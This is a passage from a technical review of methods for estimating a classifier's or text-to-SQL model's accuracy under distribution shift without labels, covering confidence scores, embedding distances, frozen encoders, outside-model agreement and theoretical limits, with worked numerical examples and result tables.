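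The nuclear norm doesn't use the source labels, but it is highest when the classes are about equally common, so it has a milder form of COT's weakness. Deng and colleagues tested this by removing images from some classes. When the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable, while average confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable. They suggest estimating the target's label mix and adjusting the scores to it. Another score they tested takes the expected label mix from an outside model.

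### Matrix norm and normalised logits

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the softmax function. A logit is proportional to the distance between an embedding and a class's decision boundary, so it should help indicate how secure an answer is. Under shift, however, each logit also contains some error, and softmax raises $e$ to the power of the whole logit, including that error.

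Their remedy is to replace $e^z$ with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $1 + z + z^2/2$, when the model seems poorly calibrated. For logits of 6 and 2, softmax gives a confidence of 0.98. The replacement turns the logits into 25 and 5, so the confidence is 25/30, or 0.83. The ranking of the classes is the same, but a large logit counts for less. Xie and colleagues then combine all the normalised values $Q_{ik}$ into one score, a matrix norm:

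$$S = \left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k'=1}^{k} Q_{ik'}^{\,4}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. Unlike the nuclear norm, this score does not depend on how predictions are spread over the classes, so it would be the same for the first two rows of the table above.

On PACS, which tests shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the new normalisation raised the matrix norm's $R^2$ for ResNet-18 from 0.54 to 0.83 and the nuclear norm's from 0.61 to 0.85. It did not improve average confidence, whose $R^2$ went from 0.59 to 0.57. Normalising the logits this way therefore seems to help only some scores.

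Xie and colleagues have no target labels, so they cannot measure calibration on the target to decide when to use the Taylor version. Instead, they switch to it when the model's predictions are on average close to uniform. A model that is wrong and extremely confident would not trigger the switch, although the objection is about that case. They also chose the cut-off by hand, as a fixed number. In Deng and colleagues' later comparison, on different networks and datasets, the matrix norm's average $R^2$ was 0.88, well below the nuclear norm's.

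Xie and colleagues' results also complicate the 2021 comparison with distances. The Fréchet distance had a higher average $R^2$ than average confidence on PACS (0.55 against 0.44) but a lower one on Office-Home, another set of natural shifts (0.60 against 0.77).

### Adding a distance check

In the third reply, *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023), Roschewitz and Glocker accept part of the hidden-layer view. They keep ATC but do not trust the model's confidence on inputs too far from the training data. For each input, they compute the average distance from its penultimate-layer embedding to its 25 nearest neighbours in the training data. They set a distance limit that 99% of the validation inputs satisfy. ATC then counts an answer as correct only if its confidence is above the threshold and the input's distance is within the limit.

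In the example with ten confidences, suppose that the input with a confidence of 0.98 is far from all the training data. Plain ATC counts it as correct and estimates 70%. Adding the distance check lowers the estimate to 60%.

The table gives errors in percentage points. The distance check here uses a separate limit for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

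| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs → sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs → paintings, cartoons, sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 16.7 | 14.5 | 21.4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30% across all datasets. It increased the error for the wildlife cameras, where some species were missing from the validation data, which made the limits unreliable. A version using the Mahalanobis distance also helped on most datasets, but less than the nearest-neighbour version. Roschewitz and Glocker conclude that estimators should not rely solely on model outputs.

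Roschewitz and Glocker's method counts every distant input as an error. They acknowledge that this can make the estimate far too low under an extreme shift, but argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it. That is reasonable for a medical classifier but less helpful to a company choosing between databases. It could be a serious problem for text-to-SQL, because questions about a new database with unfamiliar table names might nearly all lie beyond the distance limit, and the estimate would then be close to zero however good the queries were.

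### Output scores for language models

Most of these methods assume a fixed list of classes. A text-to-SQL model can write an unlimited number of different queries, so there is no short list of labels whose expected proportions COT could use, and no natural set of columns for the nuclear norm. Confidence is easier to transfer. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and researchers usually work with its logarithm:

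$$\log p(\text{query}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{input}).$$

The product falls as the query gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a query of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.82 and one of 60 tokens has 0.55. A workload with longer queries would therefore look harder even if the model were just as accurate. Dividing the logarithm by $T$ removes this effect but can hide a single unlikely token. Suppose 59 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the sixtieth, a column name, has 0.4. The geometric mean is still 0.98, although the query is probably wrong.

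Probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, which may be harmless. For example, two queries can use different names for the same temporary table and return the same result. To compute semantic entropy, we sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and take the entropy over the groups. If ten sampled queries return three different results, with counts of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten return the same result, the entropy is 0, even if that result is wrong because the model always assumes the wrong start of the fiscal year. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) estimates semantic entropy from the answers alone, without token probabilities. Its experiments test the score on individual answers, and the method would still need an evaluator to turn the scores into an accuracy for a dataset.

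Token probabilities are not always available, though *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors that have let users read them. It also notes that entropy should be computed over all possible output sequences, so a value computed from single tokens is probably slightly too low.

A more flexible approach is to learn from labelled data how the model's output probabilities relate to its accuracy. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) does this for science and mathematics questions. A small model, trained on labelled benchmarks, uses the entropy of the language model's output to predict the probability that each answer is correct. The estimated accuracy on a new benchmark is the average of these probabilities. The experiments cover nine language models and ten benchmarks, with all 385 possible training groups of one to four benchmarks. This design is useful because it separates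 the choice of output score from the choice of labelled data, which may matter just as much.

In *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on 10 datasets, using Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024. The datasets included multiple-choice questions, film reviews and questions whose answers appear in a given text. In the first experiment, the labelled data and the test data came from the same dataset.

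| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.7 |
| Average confidence with temperature scaling | 19.2 |
| ATC | 4.4 |
| Average score on the labelled data | 3.5 |
| Best single output feature, linear regression | 3.4 |
| Best combination of output features, linear regression | 3.4 |

Overconfidence cannot fully explain why average confidence fails, though Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to it. On SQuAD, one of the datasets with written answers, the model's true score was 94.4% and average confidence was off by 67.7 points. No estimate can exceed 100%, so the confidence must have been far too low. For written answers, Hu and colleagues rescaled the log-probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, which does not necessarily make them probabilities of being right. Regression can correct for an arbitrary scale, and ATC can handle one because it uses only the order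 of the scores.

Without a shift, the best output features were barely better than assuming that the new score would equal the old average, because there is little change in accuracy to predict. The harder experiment fitted the methods on one dataset and tested them on another. Errors usually rose, although they fell for some similar pairs, such as film reviews and Amazon reviews. Even the best method for each pair was off by 24.9 points when moving from commonsense questions to judging summaries, and by 26.2 points when moving from SQuAD to TriviaQA questions about Wikipedia articles. A company whose new database resembles none of its labelled ones cannot know in advance which method will be best, so its error could be larger.

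## Frozen encoders and outside models when the system is a black box

Companies often rent a model from a vendor and query it over the internet. They cannot read the weights or activations of such a black-box model, so they cannot compute distances between its hidden-layer embeddings. They may be able to compute output scores, depending on what the vendor's interface returns.

| What the company can read | What it can compute | What it cannot compute |
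|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Every descriptor described so far | – |
| Full probabilities for every possible answer | Average confidence, ATC, COT, the nuclear norm | Hidden-layer distances, scores that need raw logits |
| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | The probability of each answer, ATC, approximate entropy | Exact entropy and other scores that need the whole distribution |
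| Text only | Distances between a frozen encoder's embeddings, the mix of predicted labels, agreement among repeated answers or with another model | Anything that needs token probabilities |

Log-probabilities can be useful even when they are available for only a few tokens. The probability of a whole query depends only on the tokens that the model wrote. Entropy depends on every token in the vocabulary, but a short list of the likeliest tokens can give a close estimate. For example, if the 20 likeliest tokens hold 99.5% of the probability and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the missing 0.5% adds between about 0.03 and 0.09 nats to the entropy, depending on how evenly it spreads over the other tokens.

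Users can request at most 20 alternatives per token from OpenAI's interface, according to *openai responses options*, a settings file in a third-party software kit. OpenAI's reference documentation still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but support varies by model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as its most capable model, does not support them. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra is therefore in the bottom row of the table.

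Older models return some log-probabilities, but less reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting the log-probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per token, but the other three returned server errors when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log-probabilities to measure confidence in classification labels got an empty list whenever the request also forced the answer into a fixed format.

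That user had also switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers, because log-probabilities are not available for reasoning output. This seriously limits accuracy estimates if the company deploys the model with reasoning on, because the confidence scores were measured with it off.

### The case for an outside encoder

A frozen encoder needs none of this access. A company comparing ten models can also embed its questions once and use the same vectors for all ten.

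Measurements from a frozen encoder also stay comparable when the vendor changes the model. OpenAI's model name chat-latest points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated the model behind that name three times between June and October 2026. Hidden-layer distances from before and after an update would be on different scales, even if the company using the model could compute them. A rise in the frozen encoder's distance from 1.2 to 1.8 can only come from a change in the text.

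An outside encoder can also detect shifts that don't show up in the tested model's own features. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs in which every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors, and it learns to use only the background. In the target data, the cats are outdoors and the dogs are indoors, so every prediction is wrong. But if cats and dogs are equally common in both datasets, the proportions of indoor and outdoor scenes stay the same, so the distance between source and target in the hidden layer is zero, and the confidence scores don't change either. An encoder that represents both the animal and the background would place the target photographs where there were no training photographs.

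Even then, the choice of distance matters. Suppose the encoder has one coordinate for the animal and one for the background. Only the correlation between them has changed, so the diagonal Fréchet distance misses the shift, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Of the three distances in FusionSQL, only the sliced Wasserstein distance would detect it.

### Tests with frozen encoders

Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on five models without using their internals. Three were leading commercial models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro), and two were open models that the team treated as closed. They computed all the descriptors from frozen BERT embeddings. MetaEvaluator's average error was 4.71 points, compared with 10.87 for the next-best method, LTV, which was introduced in 2020 for black-box classifiers.

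By the earlier conversion, an error of 4.71 points is what one would expect from labelling about 72 questions, and 10.87 points from labelling about 14. When Pham and colleagues could read the hidden layers, MetaEvaluator's error on text-to-SQL was 3.66 points, equivalent to labelling about 120 questions. Losing access therefore seems to add about one point of error. But the two figures come from different sets of models, and some models' accuracy may be easier to predict. Testing the same open models with and without access to their hidden layers would give a cleaner comparison.

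The earlier comparison of BERT with Qwen2.5-72B comes from a harder test in the FusionSQL study, on three older text-to-SQL systems with no hidden layers. ATHENA, ATHENA++ and SQLizer match words to a dictionary of database terms, reason over a formal description of the subject, or assemble a query by program synthesis. Pham and colleagues represented their data in three ways: with BERT, with the last-token embedding of Qwen2.5-72B, and with TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to common ones. The table shows the average error over the three systems, in percentage points, next to that of the better GPT-5 judge.

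| Target | BERT | Qwen2.5-72B | TF-IDF | GPT-5 as judge (ArenaCmp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSQL | 7.9 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| Spider | 8.3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| Spider 2.0 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| SynSQL-2.5M | 9.1 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| BIRD | 9.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 | 12.0 |

BERT is the only encoder here that beat the judge. It is far smaller than Qwen2.5-72B, so a larger encoder is not necessarily better for this purpose, though the pooling method may explain part of the gap. Still, an error of 8 or 9 points is about what 20 labelled questions would give, and it is roughly twice FusionSQL's error on neural models. The error may be larger because a rule-based system fails for reasons that have little to do with how unusual a question is, such as a missing dictionary entry.

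The results for the individual systems are strangely regular. In all 25 combinations of method and dataset, including those with the GPT-5 judges, the error is 0.1 or 0.2 points lower for ATHENA++ than for ATHENA, and 0.1 points higher for SQLizer than for ATHENA. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.5 to 1.3 points either way, so random variation should change the order at least occasionally. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is better to rely on the ranking of the encoders than on the exact figures.

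### The missing source sample

Measuring how far deployment data has moved requires reference data to compare it with. If the company fine-tuned an open model itself, it can use the fine-tuning data. But vendors usually keep their training data secret, and a general-purpose model's training data would be too large to embed in full anyway.

In the MetaEvaluator paper, Pham and colleagues define the source sample as the model's "original training data", but they never name a dataset that fills this role for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. They almost certainly didn't have the vendors' training data, so they must have used something else. Their other text-to-SQL experiments use public benchmarks such as Spider as sources, so one of these is a plausible guess. The omission matters to anyone who wants to use the method on a closed model, because the descriptor is undefined until they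 choose a source sample.

A stand-in for the training data can work, since the evaluator only has to learn how accuracy varies with distance from some fixed point. But accuracy may be much more weakly related to distance from the stand-in than to distance from the real training data. Suppose all the data lie on a line, with the training data at 4 and the stand-in at 0. Workloads at 4 and −4 get the same estimate because they are equally far from the stand-in, even though the first is identical to the training data and the second is 8 units away from it.

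Measuring from two stand-ins would separate these workloads. If the second stand-in is at 10, the distances are 4 and 6 for one workload, and 4 and 14 for the other. A company could use several public benchmarks as stand-ins, as long as it used the same ones when fitting the evaluator.

Public benchmarks are also a problem because a commercial model may well have trained on both Spider and BIRD. The distance between them would then not reflect a real shift for the model. An evaluator fitted on public data would learn that distance does little harm to accuracy, and would overestimate accuracy on a company's private database, which is new to the model. MetaEvaluator's generated training data should reduce this problem, because the commercial models in the test are unlikely to have trained on it.

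*CAME* (2023) describes reliance on the training set as an obstacle to using these methods in practice. It instead predicts accuracy from a contrastive loss on the unlabelled target data alone. This loss is low when a network gives similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same input and different embeddings to different inputs. CAME can therefore be used when the training data is secret, but not when the activations are, because the loss is only informative about the tested model if it is computed from that model's own embeddings.

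Output scores are less affected. ATC needs labelled data to set its threshold, but any labelled dataset can serve as the source if the company can run the model on it and read the confidence scores. The estimate will be worse if confidence relates to accuracy differently on that dataset.

### One descriptor for every model

If the encoder receives only the questions and the database layout, and the source sample is the same, every model gets the same descriptor. A plain evaluator $g_\theta(\Delta)$ would then estimate the same accuracy for GPT-5.1 as for a model from 2020.

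MetaEvaluator can still tell models apart by their context vectors. This works well if one model is better than another overall or loses accuracy faster with distance, but it doesn't help if the models have different specialities. Suppose model A gets 80% right on a hospital's database and 60% on a bank's, while model B gets 60% and 80%. If both databases have the same descriptor, the evaluator must give each model the same estimate on both. Its best estimate is 70% for both models, which is 10 points off in all four cases and doesn't help the hospital or the bank choose between them.

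Embedding the answers as well as the questions avoids this. The company runs the model on both the source sample and the target workload, and encodes each question together with the query the model wrote. If one model starts to write short single-table queries where another still joins four tables, the two models get different descriptors.

Pham and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which version they used. In the MetaEvaluator paper, they define the descriptor as a difference between the model's outputs on its training data and on the new data, which suggests that they embedded the answers. In the FusionSQL test on non-neural systems, they first describe each example as an input-output pair, but later say that BERT encoded a question and its database layout. If BERT encoded only the question and layout, ATHENA, ATHENA++ and SQLizer would all have had the same descriptor, and their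 estimates could have differed only if the team had trained a separate evaluator for each system.

Pham and colleagues give an example, using embeddings from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as evidence that the descriptors respond to errors of meaning in the answers. The question asks for the average salary in each department, but the query lists every salary without averaging or grouping. The Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein descriptors are 2.10, 3.85 and 1.05, all larger than for the move from Spider to BIRD. However, the comparison is between an English question with a table layout and a piece of SQL, so a correct query might be just as far away. A better test would compare the faulty query with the correct one.

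Embedding the answers also costs more, because the company must pay for every answer. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, a labelled workload of 10,000 questions would cost about $46 if each question had 20 tokens, its database description 2,000 and the SQL answer 60. A hundred such workloads would cost about $4,600. Caching the database descriptions would make this much cheaper, and reasoning tokens would make it more expensive. MetaEvaluator has to run the new model on labelled workloads anyway to fit the context vector, so its only extra costs are for the source sample and the embedding.

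### Shifts that matter to the encoder but not to the model

The main justification for hidden-layer distances is that training pushes a network to keep the information that affects its own answers. That doesn't apply to an outside encoder. BERT, for example, was trained to predict missing words, so its embeddings reflect whatever is useful for that task.

Small differences in wording can change which query is correct. "Customers with more than 10 orders" and "customers with at least 10 orders" need different queries, but they differ by two words and will probably have very similar embeddings. A workload full of such distinctions could be much harder than the source sample but hardly any farther away in embedding space. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a 2,000-token database description has to be shortened or split. If the encoder cuts the text off, it misses about three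 quarters of the tables.

The opposite error, measuring a large shift when accuracy has barely fallen, is at least as likely. When a retailer's model moves to a hotel chain's database, almost all the nouns change, so the embeddings will move a long way. But a question about the ten most profitable hotels may be no harder than one about the ten most profitable shops. Pham and colleagues blame the poor results with Qwen2.5-72B on sensitivity to formatting, which is a problem of this kind.

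An evaluator can correct for an irrelevant change if the labelled workloads include many examples of it. For example, if vocabulary often changes while accuracy doesn't, the evaluator will learn to give less weight to the distances that vocabulary affects. But the evaluator can't recover a distinction that the encoder has lost, so it makes sense to compare several encoders on labelled workloads, as one would compare hidden layers.

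### Agreement with an outside model

A company can also ask an outside model the same questions and count how often its answers match those of the tested model. This compares the answers directly, without measuring how far the deployment data has moved from the training data.

How well agreement estimates accuracy depends on how good the outside model is. Suppose the tested model is right 60% of the time, the outside model is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and they rarely give the same wrong answer. They will agree on about 57% of the questions ($0.6 \times 0.95$), so the estimate is 3 points too low. If the outside model is right half the time, they will agree on about 30%, and the estimate is 30 points too low. Shared mistakes push the estimate up. If both models answer as if the fiscal year starts in January, for example, they will agree on many wrong answers and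 the estimate will be too high.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to reduce the dependence on the outside model by combining its predictions with those of the tested model. Their method, FRAP (fused reference alignment prediction), is for image classifiers and uses CLIP or a similar network, SigLIP, as the outside model. FRAP also needs labelled source data and full probabilities from the tested model, so it does not work with a model that returns only text.

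Li and colleagues start from the fact that if we knew the correct label of every input, we could average the probability that the tested model gives to it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_b(j \mid x_i)\,P^*(j \mid x_i).$$

Here $p_b$ is the tested model's probability for class $j$, and $P^*$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. FRAP replaces the unknown $P^*$ with a mixture of the two models' predictions, in three steps.

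**Calibration.** CLIP scores how well an image matches a description of each class, and the scores tend to be close together. Scores of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22 for cat, dog and rabbit become softmax probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, which look like a guess. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 first gives 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and a temperature of 0.01 gives 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. FRAP chooses the temperature $\tau$ that brings CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the tested model's, on average over the unlabelled target data:

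$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau > 0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{JS}\big(p_b(\cdot \mid x_i),\; p_r^{\tau}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

$p_r^\tau$ stands for CLIP's rescaled probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

**Fusion.** FRAP averages the two predictions for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model:

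$$\hat{p} = \alpha\, p_b + (1-\alpha)\, p_r^{\tau^*}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_r},$$

where $c_b$ and $c_r$ are the two models' confidences. Say the tested model gives a blurred photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and 0.1 of showing a dog, while CLIP gives 0.2 and 0.8. Then $\alpha$ is 0.53, and the mixture is 0.57 cat and 0.43 dog.

**Thresholding.** The score of an image is $\sum_j p_b(j)\,\hat{p}(j)$, which is 0.56 for this photograph. If CLIP had agreed with the tested model and given cat a probability of 0.8, the score would have been 0.78. FRAP then sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the photograph as an error in the first case and as correct in the second. ATC would treat both cases the same, because the tested model's confidence is 0.9 in each.

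### FRAP's results

Li and colleagues compared FRAP with earlier methods on 18 groups of test sets, averaging over networks, random seeds and stages of training. FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP. The best earlier method, the thresholded version of COT (COTT), had an average error of 6.72, and the two versions of ATC had 8.45 and 8.48.

The lead is narrow and comes from a few of the groups. The table gives averages calculated from Li and colleagues' results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, and the subgroup tests are the kind described earlier.

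| Test sets | FRAP with CLIP | FRAP with SigLIP | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (4 groups) | 5.2 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Familiar subgroups (4 groups) | 8.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| New subgroups (4 groups) | 5.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Other (6 groups) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| All 18 groups | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |

Without the CIFAR groups, COTT has an average error of 5.2 points and FRAP with CLIP has 6.9. One of those groups is the standard CIFAR-100 test set, which the supplement to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* lists as a natural shift, although it normally comes from the same distribution as the training data. ATC and COTT were both off by more than 12 points on it. Methods that set a threshold on source data should do very well when nothing has shifted, so these large errors may come more from how the team prepared the source data than from any weakness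 under shift.

Li and colleagues also tested the contributions of FRAP's parts. Replacing the outside model with random predictions raised the average error only to 8.10 points, still slightly better than ATC. They reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that CLIP's knowledge accounts for only about 1.6 points of the improvement. Removing the threshold raised the error more, to 10.04 points.

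The calibration step helps surprisingly little. With CLIP, the error is 6.53 points with the calibrated temperature and 6.61 with a fixed temperature of 0.01, which is close to the value CLIP learned in its own training. The calibrated temperature is better on only 7 of the 18 groups, including all four CIFAR groups. With SigLIP, fixed scaling is clearly better, and its error of 5.65 points is the lowest average in the study. This may be because calibration makes the outside model less independent. If the tested model is overconfident on the target data, FRAP makes CLIP about as confident, and so copies part of the error that CLIP was supposed to catch. Li and colleagues defend the step as protection against an outside model whose scores are badly scaled.

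They also tried simple agreement, taking the outside model's label as the truth.

| Test sets | Agreement with CLIP | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| New subgroups (4 groups) | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten and printed digits | 25.0 | 12.4 |
| Satellite images | 40.9 | 3.4 |
| All 18 groups | 10.3 | 6.5 |

CLIP recognises ordinary animals and objects well, so on new subgroups plain agreement with it was more accurate than FRAP or any of the earlier methods, but on satellite images plain agreement was useless. Fusion is somewhat less accurate than plain agreement where the outside model is good, but it avoids very large errors where the outside model is bad. That makes it a sensible choice for a company that doesn't know how well the outside model works on its data, though the company could find out by labelling a few dozen examples and checking the model on them.

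Fusion can't fully protect against a weak outside model. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured how close predictions were in meaning to the correct labels, so mistaking a cat for a dog counted as less serious than mistaking it for a lorry. The fused predictions were closer than the tested model's own in only about 30% of the experiments, compared with more than 80% on Living-17. They attribute the lower figure to CLIP's poor performance on Tiny-ImageNet, where FRAP's accuracy estimates were also about twice as far off as COTT's.

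### Second opinions on SQL

Li and colleagues leave language models to future work. FRAP mixes probabilities over a fixed list of classes, and text-to-SQL has no such list, but the agreement measure is easy to adapt. The company can have a second model write its own query for each question, then run both queries and compare the results. This requires only text from the tested model, with no source sample or evaluator.

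The GPT-5 judges in the FusionSQL study also rely on an outside model, but it assesses a query instead of writing one. Pham and colleagues found that one of the judges, BugJudge, mainly caught obvious failures and missed queries that looked right but returned the wrong result. Writing a separate query may expose such mistakes better, because the outside model doesn't start from the plausible wrong answer.

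They also objected that judges are slow and expensive. Expense is less of a problem now that OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna. At that price, reading 10,000 questions with their database descriptions and queries would cost about $2. A judge based on a current model might also be considerably more accurate than one based on GPT-5. Lower prices and better models wouldn't help with a company's unwritten rules, such as when its fiscal year starts, unless someone included them in the prompt.

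## Why a measured shift need not mean lost accuracy

A distance between two datasets measures how far the data has moved, but a model's accuracy depends on whether the new data contains more of the inputs it gets wrong. Sceptics argue that distance is too loosely related to accuracy to predict it reliably, and a small example is enough to show that one can change without the other.

### Equal distances, different accuracies

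A bank's model is given each borrower's spare income and age, both on standardised scales, and predicts whether they will repay their loan. It predicts repayment whenever spare income is above 0 and ignores age, so its decision boundary is the line where spare income equals 0. Borrowers within one unit of this line are hard to predict, and the model is right about only half of them. It is right about all the others.

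In the training data, spare income and age are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Half of the borrowers are within one unit of the boundary, so the accuracy is 75%. The bank then uses the model on three new groups, each shifted one unit from the training data.

| Group | Spare income | Age | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 75% |
| Older borrowers | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 75% |
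| Poorer borrowers | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Richer borrowers | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 100% |

The older group has moved along the decision boundary, so accuracy stays the same. The poorer group has moved across the boundary, and the richer group has moved away from it. All three are cases of pure covariate shift, because a borrower with given features is as likely to repay as before. The Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein distances are the same for all three groups. An evaluator given only these distances must therefore produce the same accuracy estimate for each group, and an estimate of 75% would be 25 points off for two of them.

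A descriptor can include the direction of the shift, as Deng and Zheng's did, but this helps only if the evaluator has learned which directions lead to difficult inputs. The model's confidence is more promising, because if the model were well calibrated, its average confidence would be 75%, 50% and 100% for the three groups.

### Only the mistakes count

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an exact formula for the loss. Write $A_S$ and $A_T$ for the source and target accuracies. If every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source, then

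$$A_S - A_T = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} - 1\right)\mathbb{1}[\text{the model is wrong on } (x,y)]\right].$$

The ratio $q/p$ is above 1 for cases that have become more common and below 1 for cases that have become rarer. The ratio affects the result only where the model is wrong, whereas a distance responds to changes anywhere in the data.

Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of the source data. One shift removes half of these correct cases, doubles the other half and leaves the cases the model gets wrong unchanged. Nearly half of the data has been replaced, but accuracy is still 95%. Another shift raises the share of cases the model gets wrong from 5% to 10%. This is a much smaller change in the data, but accuracy falls by 5 points.

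The total variation distance makes this comparison precise. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of cases, between the share of one dataset that falls into the set and the share of the other. It is 47.5 percentage points for the first shift and 5 for the second. Under covariate shift, the loss of accuracy cannot exceed this distance, because the model's mistakes are one such set. (Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit twice as high, but the factor of two is unnecessary.) A tiny distance therefore rules out a large loss, but accuracy may fall, rise or stay the same when the distance is large. The limit is also hard to use, because total variation is very difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

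In practice, accuracy can rise after a shift. On census income data, one of Nguyen and colleagues' models was 9.4 points more accurate on the target than on the source, even though detectors based on several common distances raised an alarm almost every time.

### When only the correct answers change

Now suppose the bank's new borrowers have the same incomes and ages as the old ones, but interest rates have risen and many people who would once have repaid no longer can. This is concept shift, so accuracy falls while the distances and the model's confidence stay the same. A frozen encoder cannot detect the shift either, because it receives the same inputs.

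Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels in ten datasets and left the inputs alone, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. They then measured how well their shift detector could tell the altered data from the original, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nine datasets, the detector scored within 0.03 of its score with no shift. On the tenth it scored higher, because their sampling had also changed the inputs slightly. When they changed the proportions of the classes instead, accuracy barely changed, but the detector scored at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets.

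Real concept shifts rarely leave the inputs unchanged. Higher interest rates would probably also change who applies for a loan, and a descriptor could detect that. But the size of that change would be a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

### No method works without assumptions

Garg and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method of estimating accuracy. Even if we know everything about the source distribution, including its labels, and about the target inputs, we cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target unless our assumptions allow only one $q(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

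If there is only one possibility, we can calculate the accuracy directly. For the converse, suppose two possibilities remain, A and B, and every answer is yes or no. We can build a classifier that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under A than under B, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. For example, if "yes" has probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, the classifier answers "no" and is wrong 90% of the time under A and 60% under B. Its accuracy is therefore lower under A wherever the two differ. But both are consistent with everything we know, so no method can determine which accuracy is the true one.

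Anyone who knew $q(y \mid x)$ could also build the best classifier for the target by choosing the most probable label for each input. In this sense, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best one.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. It also covers methods that must work for any classifier. For one particular classifier, we don't need to know $q(y \mid x)$ exactly, as long as all the possibilities imply the same accuracy.

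Even the choice between two standard assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, can change the accuracy inferred from the same unlabelled data. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients are ill, and 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a fever. A classifier that predicts illness whenever there is a fever is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 32% to 50%. Under label shift, half of the patients must now be ill, and the accuracy is still 80%. Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever is as likely to be ill as before, and the accuracy falls to 72%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves and state that the two accuracies differ for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because their derivation has a sign error, but the accuracies need to differ for only one classifier to show that the choice of assumption can matter.

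They list several assumptions under which estimation becomes possible:

- **Covariate shift**, if every kind of target input also occurs in the source.
- **Label shift**, if the distribution of inputs in each class is distinct enough for us to work out the new proportions of the classes.
- **Either of these for a summary of the input**, if the summary contains everything in the input that is relevant to the correct answer.

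An embedding could serve as the summary, which is a possible justification for hidden-layer methods. This justification does not apply to the earlier fiscal-year example, because the embeddings there lack a relevant fact. An evaluator such as FusionSQL relies on a different assumption, that the new shift resembles those in its training data. Thresholded confidence relies on the assumption that low scores and mistakes become more common together.

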